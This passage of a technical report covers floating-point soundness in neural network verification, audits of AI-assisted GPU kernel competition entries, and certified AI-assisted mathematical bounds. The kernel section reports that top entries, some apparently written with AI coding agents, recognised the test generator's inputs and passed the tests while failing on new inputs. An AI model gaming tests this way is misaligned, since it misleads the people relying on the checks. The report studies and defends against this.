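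Overestimation gave some protection. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, so it certified nothing false there. When Jia and Rinard designed the network themselves, though, they could make CROWN certify a false claim too. To save time, verifiers like CROWN merge successive layers into one, and the merged calculation rounds differently from the network's own.

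Jia and Rinard reject the idea of verifying a slightly larger region than one claims, such as ε = 0.1 for a claim about 0.09999, because a network can magnify its own rounding errors by any factor, so no fixed allowance is safe. The same objection to safety margins appears in the section on Muller's recurrence.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can use outward rounding and still be unsafe. They call a verifier theoretically sound if any property it verifies holds for the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if the property holds for every output that the deployed program could return, whatever order of operations its environment uses.

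An enclosure can contain the correct sum but not the sum that a program computes. Suppose that the verifier encloses 1 + 1 + 2⁵³ in double precision, working from left to right. Both additions are exact, so the enclosure is the single number 2⁵³ + 2, which is the correct sum. If a program starts with 2⁵³ instead, the result rounds back to 2⁵³ each time it adds 1. Its output is therefore 2⁵³, which is outside the enclosure. Outward rounding does not help because the verifier never has to round, and using more digits in the verifier would not help either.

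If the verifier performs its operations in the same order and at the same precision as the program, the enclosure contains the program's output, because outward rounding keeps each of the program's rounded results within the corresponding interval.

If the order of addition is unknown, a verifier could look for the orders that give the smallest and largest sums. Sorting the numbers does not reliably find them, because starting with the largest does not always give the smallest sum. For example, adding 2⁵³, 1.25, 1.25 and 1.25 in that order gives 2⁵³ + 6, while the reverse order gives 2⁵³ + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the extreme orders is NP-hard in general, which would make it impractical for long sums.

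A test of existing verifiers used versions of an MNIST network with a few added neurons that detect the precision or the order of additions and, in some environments, make the network give wrong labels. One version labels 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, running in PyTorch on a GPU, labels 0.11% correctly with a batch size of 1 and 98.11% with a batch size of 10.

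The experiment covered ten configurations of eight verifiers on the first 100 test images. The verifiers were MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN (in three configurations), GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. A configuration passed if it certified none of the images.

| What triggers the wrong labels | Triggered in the environments tested? | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Yes | 0 of 10 |
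| Order of additions, easy to detect | Yes, in 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder | Yes, in 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest | No | 0 of 10 |

The four verifiers that passed the harder order test were DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, since these tools use wider intervals or may happen to add terms in a different order.

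The last row is open to dispute, because none of the eight combinations of library, hardware and batch size triggered the wrong labels. Szász and colleagues count it as a failure because nobody can list every order of operations that a complex system might use. That follows from their definition, but a user who runs the network in one fixed environment could reasonably accept a weaker guarantee. This objection does not apply to the precision test, since 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic are both in everyday use.

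### Ordinary networks and altered ones

These networks were built to fool verifiers. The best evidence on ordinary networks comes from *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026), which attacks a certifier that computes in exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness. But the proof assumes that the network also computes exactly. On three normally trained 32-bit networks, Murray found false certificates only at tiny radii, between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search over ordinary 8-bit images found none at the radii people use in practice, between 0.141 and 0.3.

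Murray got a different result after altering the weights so that large numbers cancel in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors when computed. The altered MNIST network was almost as accurate as the original (98.33% against 98.40%), and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of the approved images, Murray found an image within the permitted distance that the network labelled differently. There were 204 such cases for Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing images, and 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9% of its approved images).

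In practice, rounding matters most when someone else supplies the network. A buyer who accepts any network that a verifier approves gives the seller a reason to look for rounding errors that the verifier misses.

### Verifying the arithmetic that runs

The most direct remedy is to verify the program itself, down to the individual bits. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports how eight general software verifiers did on 912 such tasks. Among the tools that made no mistakes, ESBMC did best, with 162 correct answers (18%). It ran out of time on 539 tasks and out of memory on the other 211. With the same settings, CBMC gave 371 correct answers but also reported 121 violations that do not exist. PeSCo accepted 10 false claims, which is a more dangerous kind of error.

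A bit-level check also needs an exact definition of the arithmetic, such as the one that *TorchLean* (2026) provides for 32-bit numbers in Lean.

Fixing the order of operations takes less work for the verifier. Interval bounds are then practically sound if they follow the same order with the same precision and rounding. But the certificate covers only that environment, so switching to the Winograd algorithm or to a processor with a shorter number format would invalidate it. Jia and Rinard therefore ask that verifiers state which implementations their results cover.

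Networks that compute with whole numbers avoid the problem, since integer addition gives the same result in any order unless it overflows. Jia and Rinard describe a version of this approach that runs on floating-point hardware. If every input to a layer and every weight is a multiple of 1/16, the exact sum of products is a multiple of 1/256. If the hardware's total error is also guaranteed to be below 1/512, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact value. However, the network has to tolerate such coarse numbers, and researchers have studied robust training much less for networks of this kind.

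Fixed-point numbers, which are whole numbers multiplied by a constant scale, are also simpler to analyse. Each binary digit of a sum depends only on the digits in the same position and a carry, whereas floating-point addition must first line up the two numbers. For floating-point numbers, *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) fixes the width of the exponent and shows that verification then needs only a polynomial amount of memory. This guarantee is weak because verification may still take exponential time.

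### Widening every bound

The remaining option is to widen the bounds enough to cover every order of summation. The error bound for sums in the first section, γ times the sum of absolute values, holds for any order. For 1 + 1 + 2⁵³ the bound is slightly more than 2, so widening the enclosure by that amount on both sides includes the stray result 2⁵³. *TAO* (2025) uses the same bound to decide how far a network's output may differ between machines. It also derives narrower bounds that hold with high probability, but those cannot support a certificate that must never be wrong.

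Murray applies this idea to a whole network. The original certifier accepts an image if the margin exceeds L·ε, where L limits how fast the margin can change with the input in exact arithmetic. Rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no such L exists for the running network. Murray's check therefore keeps the exact L and adds two allowances:

computed margin > L·ε + E₀ + E₁.

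E₀ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the original image, and E₁ bounds it at every other image in the region. With L = 2, ε = 0.3, E₀ = 0.1 and E₁ = 0.2, the margin must exceed 0.9 instead of 0.6. The program computes both bounds layer by layer. Each layer magnifies the error it receives by a limited factor and adds some of its own. The program also checks that nothing can overflow.

The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision before deployment and used the measured differences to tighten the allowances.

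| Data | Rounding ignored | Rounding covered | Rounding covered, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| EMNIST (62 handwritten characters) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes from the size of the input relative to the permitted change. The rounding allowance grows with the input, while L·ε grows with the change, and the CIFAR-10 input is about 207 times as large as the change, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. The size of the network does not explain the loss, because the EMNIST network has the same architecture. In 16-bit arithmetic, the allowances become so large that the check certifies nothing.

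Each check takes a few milliseconds. The preparation is also fast, because Murray bounds the size of the weight matrices in double precision and tracks the rounding error. For CIFAR-10, the preparation takes 19.5 seconds, whereas with exact fractions it took tens of hours. The new check also rejected every false certificate from Murray's earlier attacks. ERAN, which Murray believes is the only other public tool that covers rounding for networks of this size, certifies almost nothing in its 32-bit mode on four of the five networks compared.

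Szász and colleagues had written that they knew of no method that was sound when the order of additions can vary. Murray's check is such a method for fully connected networks whose additions use ordinary rounding, but its formal support has two gaps. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq for one fixed order of additions, and the extension to other orders relies on a textbook result. The program that runs the check is about 2,000 lines of Python and has no correctness proof.

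### A recheck of 208,020 certificates

Recurrent networks read text one token at a time and carry a state forward, so intervals have to remain useful over many steps, as they do for a differential equation. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, November 2026) certifies small networks that classify film reviews. A certificate is a claim that replacing words with synonyms cannot change the predicted label. Some hold for any number of copies of a given passage placed before the review.

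One interval can cover unlimited repetition because the networks gradually forget. Suppose that one number in the state follows the rule

new state = 0.5 × old state + input,

starting from 0, with inputs in [0.9, 1.1]. If the old state lies in [0, 2.2], the new one lies in [0.9, 2.2], which is inside the original interval. The state therefore never leaves [0, 2.2], however long the text is.

Xie and Alanwar first computed naive certificates, using double precision with ordinary rounding. They then repeated the calculation with outward rounding. The new program moves the result of each basic operation outward by one floating-point number, and the results of functions such as the exponential by four. It widens sums and matrix products by an error bound that holds for any order of addition, since the library may add the terms in any order.

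The main recheck covered 39 trained networks in 309 combinations of network and settings such as context length. All 208,020 archived certificates still held. The bounds fell by at most about 2.5 parts in 10¹¹, so rounding had made almost no difference. In an earlier recheck of other experiments in the same work, all the certificates also held.

The rechecks left out some results, including those for two older kinds of recurrent network, the LSTM and the GRU. For these networks, interval arithmetic magnifies rounding errors so much over about 1,460 unchanged tokens that rechecking would have lost every certificate. The perfect record therefore applies only to networks whose intervals don't grow too wide.

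Xie and Alanwar also ran a certificate check based on the argument about [0, 2.2]. It widens each proposed interval slightly, runs one copy of the repeated passage with outward rounding, and accepts if the result stays inside. On networks with a built-in limit on how long they retain information, 61,232 of 83,364 pairs of review and network layer (73.5%) passed with a widening of at most 10⁻⁹. The other pairs needed more widening or did not pass. A review counted as certified if either method succeeded, so this check did not confirm all 208,020 certificates.

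The trusted base includes the rechecking program, which Xie and Alanwar tested but did not prove correct. It also includes the assumption that the exponential and similar functions are accurate to within two units in the last place. They did not prove this bound, but the largest error they measured on ten million random inputs per function was 1.00 units.

Even the rechecked certificates are sound only in theory, because they describe a network that computes in exact arithmetic. Xie and Alanwar state that they do not cover a deployed 32-bit network. The two networks can forget differently. In one of their models, 11% of the first layer's forgetting factors, which correspond to the 0.5 in the example, round to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the deployed network forgets nothing at those points.

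## AI-written matrix kernels that passed their tests

In the summer of 2026, a community of graphics-processor programmers called GPU MODE held four competitions for fast matrix routines, or kernels. The organisers invited entries from "you and your agents", and some entrants used AI coding agents to write and tune their code. Fountoulakis and colleagues audited the five highest-ranked entries in one of the competitions. All five had passed every test the organisers ran but failed on new inputs from the generator used for those tests.

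### The competition and its two tolerances

The task was QR factorisation, which writes a square matrix A as a product QR. R has only zeros below its diagonal. Q is orthogonal, meaning that its columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so QᵀQ = I, where Qᵀ is Q with rows and columns exchanged. For example,

[[3, 1], [4, 2]] = [[0.6, −0.8], [0.8, 0.6]] × [[5, 2.2], [0, 0.4]].

One use of the factorization A = QR is solving Ax = b. Multiplying both sides by Qᵀ gives Rx = Qᵀb, which one can solve from the last unknown upwards.

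A kernel computes Q and R in floating-point arithmetic, so they are only approximate. The competition's checker required every returned number to be finite and set limits on two residuals:

- ‖R − QᵀA‖₁ ≤ 20nε‖A‖₁
- ‖QᵀQ − I‖₁ ≤ 100nε

Here n is the number of rows, ‖·‖₁ is the largest column sum of absolute values, and ε is 2⁻²³, the gap between 1 and the next single-precision number. Both limits are needed because setting Q and R to zero meets the first, and setting Q = I meets the second whatever R is.

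Each entry had to pass 22 test cases, then 12 more on which the organisers also timed it. The winning entry took 1.22 milliseconds. The baseline, which calls NVIDIA's QR routine, took a median of 131 milliseconds, so the winner was 107 times faster.

### Five entries on 1,050 test cases

The audit used the competition's generator, checker and model of processor. It combined the seven matrix shapes from the timed cases with ten matrix families, five settings for how ill-conditioned the matrix is, and three random seeds. That makes 1,050 test cases, but only 945 are distinct, because the generator ignores or adjusts the conditioning setting for some families.

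| Entry | Failures (of 1,050) | Families with failures (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st place | 155 | 9 |
| 2nd place | 46 | 2 |
| 3rd place | 327 | 9 |
| 4th place | 3 | 1 |
| 5th place | 357 | 10 |
| NVIDIA baseline | 0 | 0 |

The winning entry failed obviously on every rank-deficient matrix (one in which some column is a combination of the others) of order 32, 176 or 352, returning factors that contained infinite or undefined values. The runner-up failed only on matrices with rows of very different magnitudes and on batches that mixed several kinds of conditioning. The fourth-place entry used its own fast methods for some inputs and a standard routine for the rest, and all three of its failures came from the fast methods.

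Four of the five entries contained code that recognised the generator's constructions and handled them separately. One of these entries inspects four matrices in a batch of 1,024 × 1,024 matrices. If the four match the generator's pattern for nearly rank-deficient matrices, it factors only 768 of the 1,024 columns. This is safe only if the rest of the batch has the same structure. James Demmel and co-authors, whom Fountoulakis and colleagues cite, expect an AI to game tests this aggressively more often than a human developer would.

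The audit has no comparison group, so it does not show that AI agents write worse kernels than people do. Public accounts also document the use of agents for only one of the five audited entries. Its author, who was new to QR, ran nearly 2,000 experiments with coding agents in fifteen days and came fifth. The safer conclusion is that passing a fixed set of tests is weak evidence that code tuned against those tests will work on other inputs. The other competitions support this conclusion, since eighteen of the twenty top entries across all four failed on further inputs.

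Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, found the same problem on a larger scale. A public kernel-generating system had accepted 2,638 kernels after testing them on a few random inputs of one fixed shape. Shrestha ran twelve stricter checks, several of which involve no tolerance. For example, a kernel should not return a finite number where the true answer is infinite, and it should not break when the input shape changes. Of the kernels, 62.1% violated at least one requirement, and 39.5% had errors that would be unacceptable at any tolerance.

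### What a test, a proof and a certificate cover

A test covers only the inputs tried, and on a graphics processor even the same input may give a different result on the next run, because thousands of threads run at once and their timing varies. A data race occurs when two threads use the same memory, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing fixes the order of their accesses. In *SentryWard*, Wu, Vennam and colleagues (2026) found a data race in a published kernel that had passed all 1,534 of its tests. When they inserted a delay to provoke the race, 637 of the tests gave wrong outputs. In the competition audit, an entry for Cholesky factorisation, a related task, also behaved inconsistently. It failed on 85 inputs, but when the auditors reran five of them three times each, it passed every time.

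A proof about the program covers every input that satisfies the proof's assumptions, and it adds no computation when the program runs. But the proof has to model the arithmetic and the hardware correctly, and someone has to revise it when the kernel changes.

A certificate covers only the answer that the program has just returned. The check catches a wrong answer whether it came from a bad algorithm, a data race or a faulty chip. Writing code to recognise test inputs doesn't help it pass, because the checker examines the user's own input. However, the check takes time on every run, and a rejection leaves the user without an answer.

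When a check rejects an answer, the program can call a slower, more reliable routine. The fourth-placed entry already has such a routine but determines whether to use it before computing anything. If it had checked its answer and then chosen, it would have caught all three failures.

Certificates suit QR because the answer has to satisfy two simple equations. They suit some other kernels less well, such as attention, a central step in language models. An attention kernel returns the value of a long formula, and a deterministic checker generally has to compute the formula again.

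### Certifying one QR factorisation

Checking a QR factorisation requires no extra data, because Q and R are their own certificate. The checker computes the two residuals and must prove that both are within the limits, allowing for its own rounding errors.

Double precision makes this easy for single-precision matrices. The product of two 24-digit binary numbers has at most 48 digits, and a double keeps 53, so every multiplication is exact. The products cannot overflow or underflow either. Only the additions round, and the error bound for sums from the first section covers them in any order. For matrices of order 1,024, rounding can change the first residual by at most about 4 × 10⁻¹² times ‖A‖₁, whereas the tolerance is 2.4 × 10⁻³ times ‖A‖₁. A sound checker adds the rounding bound to the computed residual before comparing it with the tolerance.

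A checker that used low precision to save time would be unsound. Processors multiply quickly in bfloat16, a format that keeps only 8 binary digits. Suppose the first column of Q is a 1 followed by 1,023 entries of 1/16. Its squared length is 1 + 1023/256, or about 5, so Q is far from orthogonal. But 1 + 1/256 rounds back to 1 in bfloat16, so a checker that adds the squares in that format, starting from the top, gets exactly 1 and accepts the column.

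In IEEE arithmetic, the comparison "residual > tolerance" is false when the residual is undefined, so a checker that rejects only when that comparison is true would accept the winner's undefined factors. Requiring "residual ≤ tolerance" for acceptance would reject them. The competition's checker avoids the problem by testing for finite values separately.

The competition's checker is still a naive certificate, because it does not bound its own rounding error. Entries return Q in the usual compact form, as a list of reflections whose product is Q. The checker multiplies these out in single precision, then computes the residuals in double precision. Its result applies to the rounded product, but programs often apply the reflections one by one, which amounts to using a slightly different matrix. A rigorous check would also have to bound the difference between the two.

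Passing both limits shows that Q is nearly orthogonal and that QR is close to A. It does not show that Q and R are close to the exact factors of A. Take A = [[0.000001, 1], [0, 1]], which is already upper triangular, so Q = I and R = A. A kernel could instead return

Q = [[0, 1], [1, 0]] and R = [[0, 1], [0, 1]].

This Q is exactly orthogonal. The first residual is 0.000001, well below the tolerance of 0.0000095, so the checker accepts the factors. But the first column of Q is at right angles to the correct one, and R is singular although A is not. Using these factors to solve Ax = b would require dividing by zero.

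Requiring accurate factors would be unreasonable, however, because even a stable algorithm guarantees only small residuals, and a rank-deficient matrix can have many exact factorisations. A user who needs an accurate solution to Ax = b should certify the solution itself, for instance with the approximate-inverse bound from the section on linear systems.

The strength of the certificate also depends on the tolerance, which here grows with n. At order 4,096 the first limit allows an error of about 1% of ‖A‖₁. To see what the checker would accept, Fountoulakis and colleagues rounded each input to bfloat16 before passing it to NVIDIA's routine. The checker rejected all 300 results at orders 32 and 176, but only 49 of the 450 at orders 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096. If the checker also returned its proved bound on the residual, users could see how accurate a large factorisation is.

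The check takes about four times as much arithmetic as the factorisation. Multiplying out the reflections takes about as many operations as finding them, and each of the two residuals needs a matrix product, which takes one and a half times as many. If the check ran at the winner's speed, the total time would rise from 1.22 to about 6.1 milliseconds, and the speedup would fall from 107-fold to about 21-fold. The real time could be longer or shorter, since matrix products use the hardware more efficiently than factorisations do, but double precision is slower than single.

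A faster check is to pick a random vector x and compare Rx with Qᵀ(Ax), so the work grows with n² instead of n³. This would detect most gross errors, but any bound it gives on the residual holds only with high probability.

### VSCL and VERNA

Fountoulakis and colleagues have also begun a Lean library of numerical analysis, VSCL, because existing libraries cover so little of the subject. A keyword search of the roughly 182,000 theorems and lemmas in Lean's main mathematical library found only 13 about finite precision, conditioning, or the stability and convergence of numerical methods.

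VSCL has about 1.7 million lines and includes material from all 28 chapters of Nicholas Higham's textbook *Accuracy and Stability of Numerical Algorithms*. AI agents write the formal statements and proofs, and other agents compare each statement with the book before any agent tries to prove it. If a printed claim is false, the workflow requires a formal counterexample and a separate, corrected theorem. Lean checks the proofs, but the comparison with the book depends on the agents' judgement, and Fountoulakis and colleagues acknowledge that separate reviewers can share a mistake.

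In a test of whether the VSCL library is useful, an AI agent tried to prove each of 60 statements from research papers three times with the library and three times without it. All 360 attempts succeeded. Access to the library cut the average time by 57% when the library contained one substantial relevant result and by 62% when it contained two or more. When it contained none, searching it made the agent about 3% slower.

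VERNA is a planned tool that would use these theorems to assess kernels. It would identify the algorithm and arithmetic a kernel uses, test the kernel on inputs that tend to break unstable methods, and then issue a "certificate of trust" recording the tests, the environment and the outcomes. This certificate differs from those described elsewhere in this report because nobody could use it to confirm a new answer.

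VSCL's error bounds currently apply only when no operation overflows or underflows, so they do not cover runs that produce infinite values, as the winning entry did on some rank-deficient matrices. Until VSCL covers such cases, VERNA would need separate tests for them.

Worst-case bounds are also often loose. For the usual QR algorithm, the textbook bound on the relative error is a constant times n²u. In single precision u is 2⁻²⁴, so for a matrix of order 4,096 n²u is exactly 1, and the bound permits an error as large as the matrix. The competition's first tolerance, 20nε, equals 40nu. Even if the constant were 1, the textbook bound would guarantee this tolerance only up to about order 40. VERNA would therefore reject a kernel whose error exceeds a proved bound but would not accept one just because its error stays within the bound. A certificate for a single answer avoids this looseness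 because it uses the residual for the matrix at hand.

### Proofs about whole kernels

Several recent tools prove that a kernel computes the right formula, but only in exact arithmetic. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) explains that an optimised kernel almost never matches its reference bit for bit, because most optimisations change the order of operations. Its checker therefore compares the two over the real numbers. Wu and colleagues' tool, which also uses real numbers, verified 105 of 189 kernel configurations and flagged 64 for possible errors. *LARK* (2026), which produces Lean proofs for kernels written by language models, also assumes exact arithmetic and only tests the floating-point behaviour.

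Such proofs can rule out a wrong index or a missing term, but they don't bound the rounding error. A program that uses the right formula for Rump's expression is correct by this standard, even if rounding error makes it return the wrong value, −1.18 × 10²¹.

TensorLean, developed at Columbia University and the security company CertiK, accounts for rounding error when verifying a kernel. According to *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean* (Sutter, 2026), the user writes a specification in Lean that contains the intended formula and a tolerance. TensorLean then tries to prove that the compiled kernel has no data races, terminates, produces output within the tolerance, and leaves other memory unchanged. To show that the output is within the tolerance, it proves that the kernel would match the formula exactly without rounding, and it bounds the rounding error separately.

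TensorLean proved 83 of 149 kernel instances correct. The other 66 exposed 38 bugs, 13 of which involved numerical errors. Most of the instances, 102 of them, came from FlashAttention, a widely used set of attention kernels. TensorLean proved 56 of these correct, and the other 46 failed because of bugs in the source code. One of the bugs was a data race that had not appeared in 17,760 test runs.

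The specifications total about 10,000 lines and the kernel code about 151,000, so a reader has much less to review. But the trusted base is larger than for an answer certificate. Besides the specification and Lean's kernel, it includes a formal model of PTX, the low-level language into which NVIDIA's tools compile GPU kernels. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) notes that the trusted base of a similar approach also includes such a model.

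TensorLean also uses the automated solvers Z3 and cvc5, which must be trusted unless Lean rechecks their results. The proof also doesn't cover the translation from PTX to the final machine code. The model of the arithmetic may also be inaccurate because, as Fountoulakis and colleagues note, manufacturers may not fully specify how specialised hardware rounds internally. A QR checker that runs in ordinary double precision does not depend on how the kernel's hardware rounds.

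## AI-assisted mathematical bounds published with certificates

A mathematical bound needs only one successful check, which can take hours if necessary, whereas a user has to check a kernel's output on every run. Certificates therefore suit mathematics in which an AI system proposes the answer. *NeuralCert* (Roeling, 2026) tries this on three problems. One program searches for a good candidate, usually with neural networks. A second rebuilds the candidate in exact or ball arithmetic and writes a certificate, and a third reads only the certificate. The three programs share no code for numerical evaluation.

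### A neural candidate that failed reconstruction

The first problem comes from the Maynard–Tao sieve, a method for proving that primes keep appearing close together. It depends on a constant M_k for each whole number k. Let F be a function of k non-negative variables t₁, …, t_k whose sum is at most 1. M_k is the largest possible value (strictly, the supremum) of

(J₁ + … + J_k) / I,

where I is the integral of F². To get Jₘ, integrate F over tₘ, square the result and integrate over the remaining variables.

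For k = 2 and F = 1 everywhere, I is the area of a triangle, 1/2. Integrating F over t₁ gives 1 − t₂, and the integral of (1 − t₂)² from 0 to 1 is 1/3, so J₁ = 1/3. J₂ is the same by symmetry. The quotient (J₁ + J₂)/I is therefore 4/3, which proves that M₂ ≥ 4/3. Every admissible F gives a valid lower bound in this way, so F can come from an untrusted source such as a neural network. A proved upper bound is M_k ≤ k/(k − 1) · log k, about 1.386 for k = 2.

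If M_k exceeds 8, infinitely many stretches of whole numbers, all of the same length, contain at least three primes. A smaller k allows a shorter stretch, so the aim is for M_k to exceed 8 with k as small as possible.

An early neural run near k = 3600 scored above 8. The score was stable on a finer grid and lay below the ceiling of about 8.19 for that k, but an attempt to rebuild the function exactly failed. The search had settled on a single, sharply peaked function, and the numerical integration had used inconsistent scales, which inflated the score. Stability under refinement was unreliable evidence here, as it was for Muller's recurrence, because the finer grid did not remove the mistake. This candidate therefore gives no evidence that M_k is above 8 near k = 3600, though its failure doesn't show that M_k is below 8. Roeling later added tests to the search that compare such values with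 independent calculations.

For smaller k, the second program replaces the network's functions with polynomials that have rational coefficients, so I and the sum of the Jₘ become fractions with known denominators. The numerators are very large integers, which the program reconstructs from their remainders after division by many different primes. Suppose a numerator lies between −30 and 30, and leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and 6 on division by 11. It must be 17, because numbers with these remainders are at least 77 apart. If the bound of 30 were wrong, the numerator might be 94, and the program would still return 17. The exact arithmetic therefore relies on a proof of how large the numerators can be.

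### How much the network contributed

At k = 25, this route gives M₂₅ ≥ 3.3221511, slightly better than the 3.3221426 from Polymath8b, a 2014 collaborative project. It also improves on earlier values for k from 31 to 100. For the other values of k up to 30, a conventional numerical method still gives better bounds.

The new bounds on prime gaps come from much larger k:

| Certified bound | Primes in one stretch | Length of the stretch |
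|---|---|---|
| M_k ≥ 8.000064 for k = 3,655 | 3 | 33,118 |
| M_k ≥ 12.0000019 for k = 208,910 | 4 | 2,718,108 |
| M_k ≥ 16.00000039 for k = 11,655,069 | 5 | 214,099,720 |
| M_k ≥ 20.00000091 for k = 644,589,002 | 6 | 14,541,349,288 |

The first length is about a twelfth of the previous record. The network contributed little to these bounds. They use a product of k copies of the function 1/(c + (k − 1)t), which Polymath8b had already used. The neural search approached a similar shape, but Roeling optimised c separately and certified the formula rather than the network's output.

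The advance is in how the program evaluates the formula. An integral over 644 million variables can't be computed directly, but for a product of identical functions it reduces to a question about the sum of k − 1 independent random numbers. The Fourier transform of that sum's distribution is the transform for a single number, raised to the power k − 1. A computer can raise a number to a huge power quickly, so the work hardly grows with k. The program then uses Arb to approximate a one-dimensional integral by a finite sum. It adds proved bounds for the errors from the spacing of the sum and from the frequencies left out, then divides the smallest possible numerator by the largest possible denominator. In the last row, the lower bound that remains after allowing for all these errors exceeds 20 by less than one millionth.

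The certificate contains c as an exact fraction, the settings for the finite sum, and the claimed bound. It also records intermediate error bounds, which the checker recomputes. A separate checker confirms the patterns of k numbers used to turn the bounds into limits on prime gaps.

A finite set of certificates can also cover a long range of k. Roeling certifies lower bounds on M_k at an increasing sequence of values of k, starting from 100. Because M_k never decreases as k grows, each bound holds for every k up to the next value in the sequence. If the bound is at least the logarithm of that next value minus 0.307, then M_k ≥ log k − 0.307 for every k in between. The certificates prove this inequality for all k from 100 to 1.88 billion.

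Neural networks contributed even less to the final results in the other two problems. Roeling had planned a neural search for the second problem, on error-correcting codes, but the reduced problem had at most 15 free numbers, so an ordinary optimiser could handle it. None of the 13,600 runs beat a known bound, and Roeling then proved that no search of that restricted kind could beat one.

### A polynomial that must stay nonnegative

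The third problem is to find a function on the real line that equals its own Fourier transform, is zero at the origin and is nonnegative beyond some radius, with that radius as small as possible. Any such function proves an upper bound on the smallest possible radius. The best published bound was 0.572990.

Neural optimisation seemed to find improvements, but the linear systems for the coefficients had condition numbers of 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸. By the rule of thumb from the section on linear systems, double precision leaves no correct digits at that size. When Roeling recomputed the candidates with more digits, the improvements disappeared.

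Roeling then returned to a classical family of functions, P(u)e^(−u), where u = πx² and P is a combination of certain standard polynomials. The exponential is always positive, so only the sign of P matters. For a fixed starting point, requiring P to stay nonnegative from there on puts linear conditions on its coefficients, so linear programming can search for a solution. Bisection then finds the smallest workable starting point. The result is a polynomial of degree 38 and a certified radius of at most 0.572588700.

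Certifying this polynomial is delicate because the best candidates touch zero without crossing it. No enclosure can prove P ≥ 0 at such a point, and a tiny change in a coefficient can make P negative there. A smaller example shows the difficulty:

P(u) = u⁵ − 6u⁴ + 7u³ + 7u² + 12u − 45.

This polynomial crosses zero near u = 2.095 and touches it at u = 3. Changing −45 to −45.001 lowers P(3) to −0.001, so the last sign change jumps from 2.095 to about 3.008. In Roeling's problem, jumps like this disrupt a search that adjusts the contact points directly.

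To avoid the difficulty, Roeling rounds the positions of the contacts to fractions and then solves for the coefficients exactly. Rounding moves each contact slightly but leaves the polynomial touching zero. The checker can then confirm a factorisation, which in the small example is

P(u) = (u − 3)² · R(u), with R(u) = u³ − 2u − 5.

The square is never negative, so P is nonnegative wherever R is. To prove that P(u) ≥ 0 for every u ≥ 2.1, it is enough to show that R(2.1) is positive and that R has no root beyond 2.1.

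A Sturm chain can be used to count the distinct real roots of a polynomial R in an interval without computing them. The chain starts with R and its derivative, and each later polynomial is minus the remainder from dividing the polynomial two places back by the one just before it. If a < b and neither is a root of R, the number of distinct roots between them is the number of sign changes along the chain at a minus the number at b.

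| Chain | Sign at u = 2 | Sign at u = 2.1 | Sign for very large u |
|---|---|---|---|
| u³ − 2u − 5 | − | + | + |
| 3u² − 2 | + | + | + |
| (4/3)u + 5 | + | + | + |
| −643/16 | − | − | − |
| Sign changes | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The counts at 2.1 and for very large u are equal, so R has no root beyond 2.1. R(2.1) is 0.061, so R stays positive from there on, which proves the claim. The stronger claim that P(u) ≥ 0 for every u ≥ 2 fails because, by the same counts, R has one root beyond 2. Changing −45 to −45.001 would leave a remainder when P is divided by (u − 3)², and the checker would reject the factorisation.

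Roeling's degree-38 polynomial has nine contacts, so the squares account for degree 18 and R has degree 20. The check uses only fractions and whole numbers. The polynomial reaches about 10⁶⁹ in the relevant range, so evaluating it in floating-point arithmetic from its ordinary coefficients loses every digit at the outer contacts and makes them look like sign changes.

### Boxes that have to cover the whole domain

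*Refuting the QAOA fixed-angle conjecture* needs a different certificate because its claim concerns every point of a four-dimensional region. QAOA, the quantum approximate optimisation algorithm, can divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that many edges run between them. At depth 2, it has four adjustable angles. The conjecture concerned graphs in which every vertex has the same number of edges. It held that the angles that work best on those without short cycles perform at least as well on all the others.

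The counterexample is a graph with two sets of nine vertices, where every vertex is joined to all nine in the other set. Let T be the expected fraction of edges cut on a graph without short cycles, and K the fraction on the counterexample. The claim is that K < T at the angles that maximise T. But nobody knows those angles exactly, and a numerical optimiser may have found only a local maximum.

The proof therefore avoids finding the best angles. It first shows that some choice of angles gives T ≥ b, where b is about 0.6391275, so the best angles must also satisfy T ≥ b. It then shows that K is below T by at least 0.0029 wherever T ≥ b, which includes the best angles.

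A program built on Arb covers the region with boxes and halves each box until it can prove either T < b or K < T for every point in it. The final tree has 1,618,962 undivided boxes, and the program proves T < b on all but 13,024 of them.

The checker must confirm both that the boxes cover the region and that the bound holds on each box. Suppose a certificate for the claim that x² < 0.6 on [0, 1] supplies only the pieces [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 0.75]. The bound holds on both pieces, but the claim is false at x = 0.9, which neither piece contains. The QAOA checker rebuilds every box from the recorded splits and confirms that the boxes tile the region exactly. It then proves the required bound on each box again, using the mpmath library instead of Arb. Flyspeck similarly covers the domain by replaying its subdivisions.

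Generating the tree took about 410 seconds, and the recheck took about two hours. That is roughly 4 milliseconds per undivided box.

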